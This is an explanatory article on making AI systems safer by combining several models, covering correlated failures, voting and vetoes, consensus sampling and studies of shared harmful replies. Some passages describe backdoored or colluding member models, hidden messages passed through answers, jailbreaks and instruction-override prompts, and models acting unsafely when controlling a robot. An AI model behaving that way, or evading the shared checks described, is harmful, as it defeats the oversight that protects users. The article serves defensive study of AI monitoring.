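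Here θ is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. One such program fails at a rate equal to the average of θ across inputs, and two randomly chosen programs fail together at a rate equal to the average of θ². The average of θ² exceeds the square of the average of θ by the variance of θ, so programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. For instance, two of the screening models fail together on 5.1% of harmful requests, compared with 1.3% if they failed independently.

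Eckhardt and Lee also showed that as a majority vote includes more programs, its failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of programs fail, plus half the share on which exactly half fail. That limit is 10% in the example. If no more than half of the programs fail on any input, a majority vote is on average at least as good as a single program.

Even then, variation in difficulty can increase the number of versions needed for high reliability. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion would take five versions if failures were independent, but it takes seventeen with the variation in difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they made up plausible values and called for data.

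### Programs written separately, by students and by AI

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students weren't allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs.

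Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 127 expected if failures were independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis affected programs from both universities, so they can't be due to a common teacher. In one case, programmers had to test whether three points lie on a straight line. This is true if the angle at one of the points is either 180 degrees or zero, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. The oversight made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of those same inputs.

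Knight and Leveson tested only one small program. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. Of these, 27 never failed in a million runs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common fault was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

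Ron and colleagues then took a majority vote for every possible trio of programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios, a drop they call the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with AI programmers. But one program, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of the single-program average. Voting works well against that kind of failure because two sound programs outvote the bad one.

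Voting worked much less well against the shared fault. The published totals fit exactly if eighteen programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Any trio with two of those eighteen also fails on those inputs, however good its third member is. In 4,131 trios, almost a quarter of the total, two of the eighteen were grouped with a program that never failed. Voting in these trios amplified failures relative to the best member, from zero to 419.

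But the perfect programs would have been hard to identify in advance, because a fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has only about an 8% chance of showing up in 200 random tests. A vote among all 48 programs would have avoided the problem, because only 21 of them ever failed, so the majority could never be wrong. This is the favourable case in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, in which no input makes more than half of the programs fail.

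### How often two models fail together

For two models, the failure rates and the error correlation ρ are enough to calculate how often both fail. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this calculation for systems in which one model checks another and nobody notices an error that both make. If the models fail at rates p₁ and p₂, both fail at the rate

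p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, since a yes-or-no event with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

The rate at which both models fail can't exceed min(p₁, p₂), the smaller of the two failure rates. Suppose the models fail on 10% and 5% of requests. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.5%. If ρ is 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.065, and both fail on about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, reached when the weaker model fails on every request that the better one does. The weaker model therefore catches 90% of the better model's failures if their errors are independent, but only about half if ρ is 0.3.

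The upper limit also restricts ρ. With failure rates of 10% and 5%, ρ can't exceed 0.69, even if the overlap is complete. ρ can reach 1 only if the two models have equal failure rates. The same value of ρ can therefore mean near-total overlap for one pair of models and moderate overlap for another, so comparing how often both models fail at once is safer.

A less correlated checker isn't always better. If the 10% model is replaced by one with a ρ of only 0.1 but a failure rate of 30%, both models still fail together on 2.5% of requests. Gorbett and colleagues point out that greater diversity can bring more errors, and the formula shows whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

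### A ceiling on choosing among answers

With more than two models, the number that matters most is the all-fail rate β, the share of requests on which every member fails. Chen uses it to set a limit on every rule that returns one member's answer, whether it is a router, a vote or a cascade. The proof is short:

1. On a request where every member fails, every available answer is a failure.
2. The rule returns one of those answers, so it fails too.
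3. Such requests make up a share β of the total, so the rule succeeds on at most 1 − β.

A perfect selector would reach this ceiling, because it finds a good answer whenever there is one. No selection rule can therefore improve on the best single model by more than that model's failure rate minus β. Chen states the result for accuracy, but the proof works for any pass/fail standard, including one for harm. If a system asks the same model several times, β must count only the cases where every answer it receives fails.

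In the screening example, β for five models is 1.7%. The best single model misses 11.5% of harmful requests, so a selection rule could lower that rate by at most 9.8 percentage points. The majority vote lowers it by 3.0 points. The veto lowers it by the full 9.8 because it blocks a request when any model objects. This also means that it blocks a harmless request if even one model objects by mistake.

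A low β doesn't mean that a vote will do well. With 21 screening models, β is below 0.01%, but a majority vote still misses 9.7% of harmful requests. At least one model almost always spots the disguised request, but the majority can outvote it. A high β is more informative because it rules out a large gain from any router or vote before anyone builds one.

### Why pairs of models don't reveal β

Researchers usually report how strongly pairs of models' errors correlate. It would be convenient to calculate β from these correlations, but for three or more models this is impossible. Chen explains why with a common-shock model. With probability π, a request defeats every model at once, perhaps because they all learned the same false fact. On all other requests, each model fails independently with probability α₀. For m models, the all-fail rate is then

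β = π + (1 − π)α₀ᵐ

As m grows, the second term vanishes but π remains. No number of additional models can bring β below π.

The screening example has no requests of this kind, since each model has a 30% chance of catching even a disguised request. But a common-shock model with π = 4.6% and α₀ = 7.2% gives exactly the same values for everything that can be measured from pairs of language models, including a ρ of 0.37.

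| | Screening example | Common-shock model |
|---|---|---|
| One model fails | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Two models both fail | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Majority of five fails | 8.5% | 4.9% |
| All five fail | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| All twenty fail | under 0.01% | 4.6% |

The right choice of system depends on which column describes a company's models, and a company that has measured failures only in pairs of models can't tell. In the screening example, replacing a majority vote of five with a veto cuts missed harms by four fifths. In the common-shock model, the same change cuts them only from 4.9% to 4.6%, which would hardly justify the extra refusals.

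Chen's formal proof needs only three models. Each fails on half of requests, and each pair fails together on a quarter, so any two appear to fail independently. These same pairwise measurements can occur with different values of β. If exactly two models fail on three quarters of requests and none fail on the rest, β is zero. If exactly one model fails on three quarters of requests and all three fail on the rest, β is 25%.

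The only reliable way to find β is to give every model the same requests and count how often they all fail. Estimates that assume the models fail independently can be far too low. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independence predicts fewer than one.

### Refusals and new answers

The ceiling doesn't apply to a veto or a synthesis, because both can return something no member wrote. Even if all three models in the paracetamol example answered "eight", a veto could prevent the failure, because a model that leaves out body weight when it writes an answer may flag the omission when it checks another model's. But the checks have their own all-fail rate, because a harmful draft gets through whenever every checker misses the problem.

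A system can also refuse whenever its members disagree, without working out which of them is right. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in the Gothenburg area that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The Airbus A310 used a similar system for some of its wing controls. It disconnected if the two outputs differed by more than a set amount, and the crew could then land safely using backup procedures. Under such a rule, different errors stop the system, and only matching errors cause an undetected failure.

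Eckhardt and Lee did not count detected disagreement as a benefit, because they were considering critical functions, such as flight control, that have no safe state to fall back on. A chatbot can usually refuse safely, but for the patient with ten days of alprazolam left, a refusal is itself dangerous.

Synthesis can also succeed when every model fails. One model might give the right dose but omit a warning, while another includes the warning but gets the dose wrong. A final model could combine the correct parts into a good answer, but it could also combine the wrong parts. A rule that returns a member's answer unchanged can't fail when every member succeeds, but a synthesis can, so the members' failure rates set neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often synthesis fails.

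## A method with a guarantee: answer only what several models would have said

Votes and vetoes on harmful content work only if some models recognise the harm, but some harms can't be seen in the output, such as a security hole planted in a program or a message hidden in a picture of a cat. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, cite proofs that no inspector, human or machine, can reliably detect such harms. They propose consensus sampling, a combination rule that doesn't depend on detecting them. It returns an answer only if several models were reasonably likely to write it, and otherwise abstains. If enough of the models are safe, a theorem limits how often the system gives a harmful answer, and nobody has to measure error correlations first.

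The idea comes from copyright protection. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) trained models on separate parts of a dataset and drew outputs only where the models agreed, so that the outputs would rarely reproduce a work that only one model was trained on.

### The median of several probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer and draws one at random according to those probabilities. It can also calculate the probability that it would have written another model's answer by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to each successive word fragment.

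Suppose three models give a particular harmful answer probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.6. The average is about 0.2, but the median is only 0.002. Raising the third model's probability to 1 would not change the median, and lowering it to 0 would only reduce the median to 0.001. As long as most of the models are safe, the median lies between the lowest and highest probabilities that the safe models give.

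A system could draw its answers in proportion to these medians. But the medians usually add up to less than 1, so the system has to scale them up, which also raises the probability of harmful answers. The size of this increase depends on the overlap between the safe members, which is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smallest probability that any safe member gives to each answer. Overlap ranges from 0 for models that never give the same answer to 1 for identical models.

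Kalai and colleagues prove that the median rule's risk is at most the sum of the safe members' risks divided by their overlap. If two safe members each have a risk of 0.1% and their overlap is 0.2, the limit is 1%. If their overlap is 0.001, the formula gives 200%, which is uninformative because risk can't exceed 100%. Calculating the overlap requires knowing which members are safe, and there is no known efficient way to draw answers from the median distribution.

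### The algorithm

Consensus sampling avoids both problems. Its user chooses s, the number of the k members to assume safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k members at random and have it write a candidate answer.
2. Calculate the probability that each member gives to that answer.
3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k.
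4. Return the answer with a probability equal to that ratio.
5. Otherwise, go back to step 1. After R failed attempts, abstain.

For example, suppose there are three members, two of them assumed safe. If the members give a harmful candidate probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.6, the ratio is 0.001 to 0.2007, so the algorithm accepts it only 0.5% of the time. If they give a harmless candidate 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, the ratio is 0.225 to 0.25, and the algorithm accepts it 90% of the time. The algorithm makes both decisions without any model judging whether the answer is harmful.

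### Why the risk is limited

The theorem holds separately for every prompt:

risk of a harmful answer ≤ R × average risk of the s safest members

The proof is short:

1. In one attempt, the algorithm draws a given answer with a probability equal to the average of all k members' probabilities. It then accepts the answer with the ratio from step 3, whose denominator is the same average. The two cancel, so one attempt returns that answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest.
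2. That average can't exceed the average probability that the s safest members give to the same answer.
3. Adding this up over all harmful answers, one attempt returns a harmful answer with a probability no higher than the average risk of the s safest members.
4. With R attempts, the risk is at most R times as high.

Suppose three members give harmful answers with probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.6. A member picked at random gives a harmful answer 20% of the time. With s = 2 and R = 5, consensus sampling does so at most 5 × 0.001 = 0.5% of the time. This bound holds even if an attacker built the third member, and for any definition of harm.

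Kalai and colleagues also show that the bad member has no more influence than someone who sees five answers drawn from the safe members and picks one or none. The system can therefore give a harmful answer only if one of those five was harmful. The bad member can also send at most log₂ 6 bits (about 2.6) in a hidden message, because the choice has only six options.

Even with the guarantee, the system can do worse than the best single model, which in this example fails only 0.1% of the time. If there are just two possible answers, one harmful and one harmless, the system's actual risk is 0.14%, far better than picking a member at random but slightly worse than the best member. With s = 1 and R = 1, the system can never give harmful answers more often than the best member, but in this example it would abstain 60% of the time.

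### When two members share the fault

Now suppose the second member has the same fault as the third, so the risks are 0.001, 0.6 and 0.6. The two safest members have an average risk of 30%, and five times that is 150%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With the same two possible answers, the system gives the harmful one 43% of the time, compared with 40% for a member picked at random, because two of the members are now likely to give that answer.

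Setting s = 1 brings the limit back to 0.5%, since a single safe member is then enough. The actual risk falls to 0.23%, and the system abstains about 8% of the time. But one bad member can then block every answer by giving negligible probabilities to whatever the others write, and no setting helps if all the members share the fault.

The method is therefore better suited to stopping backdoors than jailbreaks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular prompt triggers, and an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s members. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, are harder to stop because some work on many models. Adam Kalai (2025), in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, gave a rough figure of 5% for the chance of jailbreaking a current model. Multiplying that by ten attempts gives a limit of 50%, which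 is too high to be useful. The guarantee is more useful for harms that a safe model would almost never cause by accident, such as planted security holes.

### What the guarantee costs

The main drawback is abstention. If one attempt succeeds with probability Z, the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ after R attempts. With three members, two of them safe and with an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, so the system could abstain up to 59% of the time after five attempts. Guaranteeing abstention below 5% would take 29 attempts, which would raise the limit on risk from 0.5% to 2.9%. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other rule can lower the worst-case risk without abstaining more often, so reducing both requires models that overlap more.

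The overlap between models shrinks as answers get longer. Suppose one model writes "can't" 90% of the time and another writes "cannot" 90% of the time. If an answer contains one such choice, their overlap is 20%. If it contains ten independent choices, their overlap is below 0.2%, even if the models agree completely on the content. Real models tend to stick with whichever style an answer starts in, which increases the overlap somewhat. Still, Kalai and colleagues report little overlap in the copyright experiments, even between models trained by the same method.

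Kalai and colleagues suggest using the method for short, tightly specified answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula. For longer answers, they suggest having a small, trusted model do all the writing, with short hints from several larger models. The members would then be copies of the small model given different hints, so their styles should be similar.

The method also requires access to the models' probabilities. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reports that Google's interface gives developers only the 20 most likely word fragments at each step, that OpenAI's gives no probabilities for GPT-5 models, and that Anthropic has never provided any. But one developer, in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, could still get probabilities from GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off, and another, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, could get them from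 Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Reasoning also makes the probabilities hard to calculate, because a model's probability of giving an answer depends on all the lines of reasoning that could have led to it. In practice, a company would probably have to run open-weight models itself. It would also have to trust the reported probabilities, since the proof doesn't cover a member that misreports them.

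The guarantee applies to each prompt separately, so it also weakens over many prompts. If each answer independently has the full 0.5% risk of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 is 39%. At 2.6 bits per answer, 1,000 answers could carry a hidden message of about 320 characters.

### Tests on language models

Kalai and colleagues' experiments use synthetic distributions and images. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tried consensus sampling on small language models, as a baseline for their own method. In one test, they trained one model to start its answers with "Eagle" and another to start with "Topaz". Each model then assigned extremely low probability to the other's answers, and consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests.

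Another test used six versions of one model, five trained on harmful medical advice and one on sound advice. Consensus sampling avoided harm mostly by not answering. It answered only 89 of 320 medical requests, and two of those answers were harmful. The original model, before this training, answered all 320 and gave three harmful answers.

In a third test, which used one version trained on harmful advice and three trained on sound advice, the choice of s strongly affected how many requests the system answered. With s = 1, it answered two of 80 medical requests. With s = 3, it answered 78, and one answer was harmful. Alone, the member trained on harmful advice gave 39 harmful answers to 80 requests, and the others gave two, three and five. With s = 3, the system therefore did about as well as its best member, although nobody had specified which members were safe.

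The theorem contributed little to that result, because with these failure rates and the 20 attempts that Narang and colleagues allowed, it guarantees only that the risk is below about 83%. The three sound members were also trained on the same data and differed only in random seed, so their outputs probably overlapped far more than those of models from different companies would. The system answered about 90% of requests even with s = 1 when the task was to identify what a user was asking for in a command, which requires only a short, structured answer.

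Narang and colleagues' own method avoids most abstentions by checking agreement at every word fragment instead of on the complete answer. One version departs from the original model's probabilities only where all the members changed them in the same direction. It answered all 80 medical requests, and only three or four of the answers were harmful, even when three of the four members had learned harmful advice. It also identified 87% of commands correctly, compared with 66% for the original model. But Kalai and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this version, and much of the version's safety probably comes from the original model, which gave one harmful answer in 80.

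A looser version required support from only three of the four members, and it gave more harmful answers as more members shared faults. It gave 1 harmful answer in 80 with one bad member, 13 in 80 with two, and 36 in 80 with three.

### A successor that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes reliable consensus sampling, which never abstains. It makes the same R attempts but keeps the rejected candidates. If every attempt fails, it shortlists up to s candidates that came closest to acceptance. It then adds up each candidate's k − s largest probabilities and returns the candidate with the highest total. Ignoring the smallest probabilities stops bad members from blocking a good answer by giving it a very low probability. But with three members and s = 2, each candidate's total is just the highest probability that any one member gives it. A bad member that puts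 nearly all its probability on one harmful answer can therefore cause that answer to be returned, if it makes the shortlist.

Removing abstention adds a term to the limit on risk, equal to the probability that the original algorithm would have abstained, (1 − Z)ᴿ, multiplied by the probability that the final choice is harmful. The paper treats this term as negligible for large R, but when overlap is low, making it small takes so many attempts that the original limit becomes useless. The new limit guarantees almost nothing where the original algorithm would nearly always abstain, as it did on the medical requests with s = 1.

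The paper compares the two algorithms in simulations, where it creates unsafe members by distorting the probabilities of safe ones. It counts how often the final answer came from a safe member, which isn't quite the same as how often the answer was harmless. The table gives the averages for panels in which fewer than half the members were unsafe.

| Result | Consensus sampling | Reliable consensus sampling |
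|---|---|---|
| Answer from a safe member | 20% | 83% |
| Answer from an unsafe member | 8% | 17% |
| No answer | 72% | 0% |

The paper presents this as a large gain in safety because its "safe rate" counts an abstention as a failure. The successor is more useful, but it also returned answers from unsafe members twice as often. When those members colluded, the share rose from 16% under the original algorithm to 32%.

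## How often different models make the same mistakes

Votes, vetoes and consensus sampling all work less well when the combined models fail on the same requests. Researchers have mostly measured how often this happens using exam questions, because public leaderboards already hold thousands of answers from hundreds of models, and a computer can mark each answer right or wrong.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

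Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two of these leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, had 71 models' answers to 14,042. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the average pair matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

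Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because exam writers often include a wrong option that reflects a common misunderstanding, and two students who have never met may both choose it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to right than others. The reason models choose the same wrong answer hardly matters to the result of a vote. If two of five models are right, the right answer still gets the most votes when the other three each choose a different wrong option, but it loses if all three choose the same one.

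The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often both are wrong. It could be 60% for two models that both fail on one question in a hundred, or for two that both fail on one in three.

More accurate models matched more often on their errors. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with a match rate about 5.5 points higher, while on Hugging Face the difference was only about 1.4 points. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is needed because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. Their measure is

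κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would choose the same answer if they answered independently and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, for a total of 65.3%. If they actually give the same answer to 80% of the questions, κ is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or 0.42. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance. The full version of κ also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so a model that gives two options 51% and 49% doesn't count as firmly choosing the first.

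Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its own group. Similarity, measured by κ, tended to be higher among more accurate models. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend. But κ, like the match rate, rises when a wrong option is tempting, and the best models may make mistakes only on questions with the most tempting wrong options.

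Newer models seem to fit the pattern. On 400 pairs of replies, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured an average error correlation of 0.20 among five small open-weight judges and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies.

The small judges still fail together more often, because they make more errors. Each small judge was wrong about 34% of the time, and each of the three frontier judges about 8%. At those error rates, the formula for two models gives a joint error rate of about 16% for two small judges and about 5% for two frontier judges.

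Gorbett and colleagues found little benefit from mixing model families. They gave pairs of open-weight models the same true-or-false claims and read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairs from different families had an average ρ of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Yet both models accepted the same false claim almost as often in mixed pairs (8.9% of the time) as in same-family pairs (9.8%), and mixed pairs did slightly worse when the activations were read another way. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they shared a family.

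### How many votes a panel is worth

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.391 (Kohli writes this correlation as φ, which is the same quantity as ρ).

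The variance formula for averaged forecasts turns this correlation into an effective number of votes. Setting σ²[1 + (k − 1)φ] / k equal to σ²/n, the variance for n independent judges, gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Five of the judges are already worth almost two votes. As the panel grows, n approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the panel up to three votes.

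The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items and simulated how well each panel would have done if its judges had kept their error rates but made errors independently.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
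| Sentence pairs, main set | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing between two explanations | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Kohli identified the best judge from the same items, but with 1,000 of them, luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 6.5 points.

The sentence pairs were often ambiguous, but that doesn't account for most of the overlap in the judges' errors. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items in the main set, and on many of the others a judge could be marked wrong for siding with a large minority of humans. Yet even on the 179 clearer items, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the results slightly worse, raising the correlation to 0.456 and lowering the panel's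 accuracy to 69.2%.

Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer on 29 and split between the two wrong options on the other 22. A system that answered only when all nine agreed would have answered 319 items and got 9.1% of them wrong, compared with 28% for the majority vote, but it would have declined to answer more than two thirds of the items.

The effective number of votes measures how much a panel's errors overlap, not how accurate the panel is. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the three frontier judges had only 1.4 effective votes, but their majority was right on 93.3% of items. A mixed panel of six frontier judges and five small ones had 3.8 effective votes and was right on 91.5%. The order reversed on 300 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related preferences. The mixed panel was right on 71.3% of these pairs, while the frontier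 majority was right on 68.0%, below the three judges' individual average of 71%. The mixed panel's lead is only about ten pairs, so this is weak evidence for mixing strong and weak judges. It does suggest that frontier models have much less of an advantage in judging safety than in judging ordinary answers.

### Requests that defeat every model

Pairwise measurements can't determine the all-fail rate β, so Chen measured it directly by giving the same questions to up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

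| Questions | Models | All models failed on | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0–3% |
| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

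The counts are small, so the intervals are wide. But adding models to a pool cannot raise β, because each one might solve a problem that the others failed. Any three of the 67 models would therefore have failed together on at least the 17 problems in the first row, and probably on more.

Chen then checked whether the pairwise correlations could have predicted the 5.2%. The usual method assumes that each question has one hidden level of difficulty that raises or lowers every model's chance of failing. It predicted 2.1% when fitted to the average correlation between pairs, and only 2.3% when fitted to each pair's correlation separately. The real rate was about 2.5 times the first prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. The prediction is exact for two models and gets worse as the pool grows, as it would under the common-shock model. The ratio was higher on the harder mathematics set,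 at 8.3, mostly because the measured correlation was lower. At the same correlation as the first set, it was 3.3.

The two science rows use the same questions in different formats. When the answer options were removed, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51% on the models and questions common to both tests, and the share of questions that every model got wrong rose from nothing measurable to about one in eight. Lucky guesses on the multiple-choice version explain part of this difference. If 18 models know nothing and each guesses at random among four options, the chance that they all miss is 0.6%. A perfect selector would score the lucky guess as a success, but no real router or vote could identify it.

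A panel of five models marked the free-response answers, and β depends heavily on how many of them had to accept an answer for it to count as correct. It would be 24.1% if all five had to agree and 3.8% if one were enough. Some joint failure remains under every rule. Multiple choice doesn't always prevent it either, since Kohli's nine judges all failed on 5.1% of items that had only three options. Guessing helps a pool only when its members are unsure, not when they all confidently misread a sentence in the same way.

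A majority vote can appear to fall far short of a perfect selector, which would choose the right answer whenever at least one model gave it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, well above the average model's 0.75 but below four of the individual models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect selector would have scored 0.984. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer but that no vote can recover it.

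The 98.4% figure can't support that conclusion by itself. If fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. These models weren't guessing at random, since even the worst scored 0.577, but the figure doesn't show whether a lone correct model knew the law or got lucky.

The five questions that every model missed are also weak evidence that the models share gaps in legal knowledge. On two of them, the right answer was an option such as "both" or "none of the above", which models tend to avoid. One depended on a document that the models never received, one was ambiguous, and one depended on a contested doctrine. A faulty question looks the same as a shared failure in the totals, and a few faulty questions can greatly change a count as low as five or seventeen. Someone has to read the questions before treating β as a property of the models.

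In a more practical example, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, then simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the models' rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any employer. With the real rankings, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so 20% isn't an error rate, but when one model underrates an applicant, the others may underrate them too.

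### Harmful answers compared request by request

Nearly all of this evidence concerns wrong answers, and it may be a poor guide to harmful ones. A model that gives a correct recipe for a poison has failed because it complied, not because it lacked knowledge. Models that get the same fact wrong could still refuse different requests, and the same adversarial prompt could work on models with different knowledge. Few studies give several models the same requests and report on those that drew harmful replies from all of them, and most of these studies publish only one or two totals.

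The most detailed study is *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, by Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026). They gave 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. About half the prompts were malicious, either asking for something harmful or trying to override the model's instructions. Another model judged whether each reply complied with a malicious request. The share of harmful replies ranged from 1.5% to 6.2% across the seven models. A total of 509 prompts drew a harmful reply from at least one model, 159 from exactly one, and 18 from all seven, so β is 18/6,000, or 0.3%.

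The safest model, Qwen 2.5 14B, gave harmful replies to about 90 prompts. On roughly four fifths of those, at least one other model replied safely. A good combination rule could therefore prevent more harmful replies than the low failure rates might suggest. A system that refused whenever any of the seven models refused would have let through about 18 harmful replies instead of 90, although the published totals don't show how many harmless requests it would have blocked.

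A majority vote would have done worse than the safest model, Qwen 2.5 14B. The seven models gave 1,535 harmful replies. The 159 prompts that drew a harmful reply from only one model and the 18 that drew one from all seven account for 285 of these. The other 332 prompts account for the remaining 1,250, so at least 85 of them must have drawn harmful replies from four or more models. Adding the 18 gives at least 103 prompts on which most of the models complied, compared with about 90 for Qwen 2.5 14B alone. The difference may be small, and choosing the single model over the vote requires knowing that it was the safest. Letting any one model veto a reply can instead prevent failures with the same models and prompts.

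These models are small, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The standard of harm was also hard to apply consistently. Of the same 1,050 replies, one human annotator marked 161 as harmful and another marked 103. Mishra and colleagues used a fixed set of prompts, many of them ordinary, so their results give little evidence about how often models fail together against a determined attacker. When every prompt is adversarial, models can fail together far more often. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), all three models gave harmful answers to 200 of 480 adversarial prompts, or 42%. If the models had failed independently at the same average rate, all three would have failed on at most 27% of the prompts.

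Joint failure was rare in *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test of seven models. Only three prompts drew unacceptable replies from every model in at least two of three runs. But this hardly matters for combining the models, because their failure rates were so unequal. Claude Fable 5 gave unacceptable replies to 2.3% of prompts and GPT-5.4 to 58.0%, so no router or vote could improve on Claude Fable 5 by more than 2.3 percentage points. Four of the seven models failed on more than 30% of prompts, so a majority vote could easily do much worse than Claude Fable 5, depending on how often those four failed on the same prompts.

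More recent models can still fail together when they act instead of chat. *SayDo* (2026) compares how six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, handle hazardous tasks in conversation and when controlling a robot. With a simulated robot, the share of unsafe attempts ranged from 5% on one task to 98% on another, called "culture spill". Four models attempted culture spill ten times each, and 39 of the 40 attempts were unsafe. Each model therefore acted unsafely at least nine times, and a vote among them would not have helped. When the models only described in chat what they would do, 37% of replies about the same task were unsafe, so a company that measured shared failures in chat would have badly underestimated them.

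On three other tasks, between 42% and 50% of attempts with the simulated robot were unsafe. These figures combine results from different models, so they could mean that every model fails about half the time, in which case a second model might often catch the first one's mistakes. They could also mean that about half the models always fail, in which case the outcome depends entirely on which model is used.

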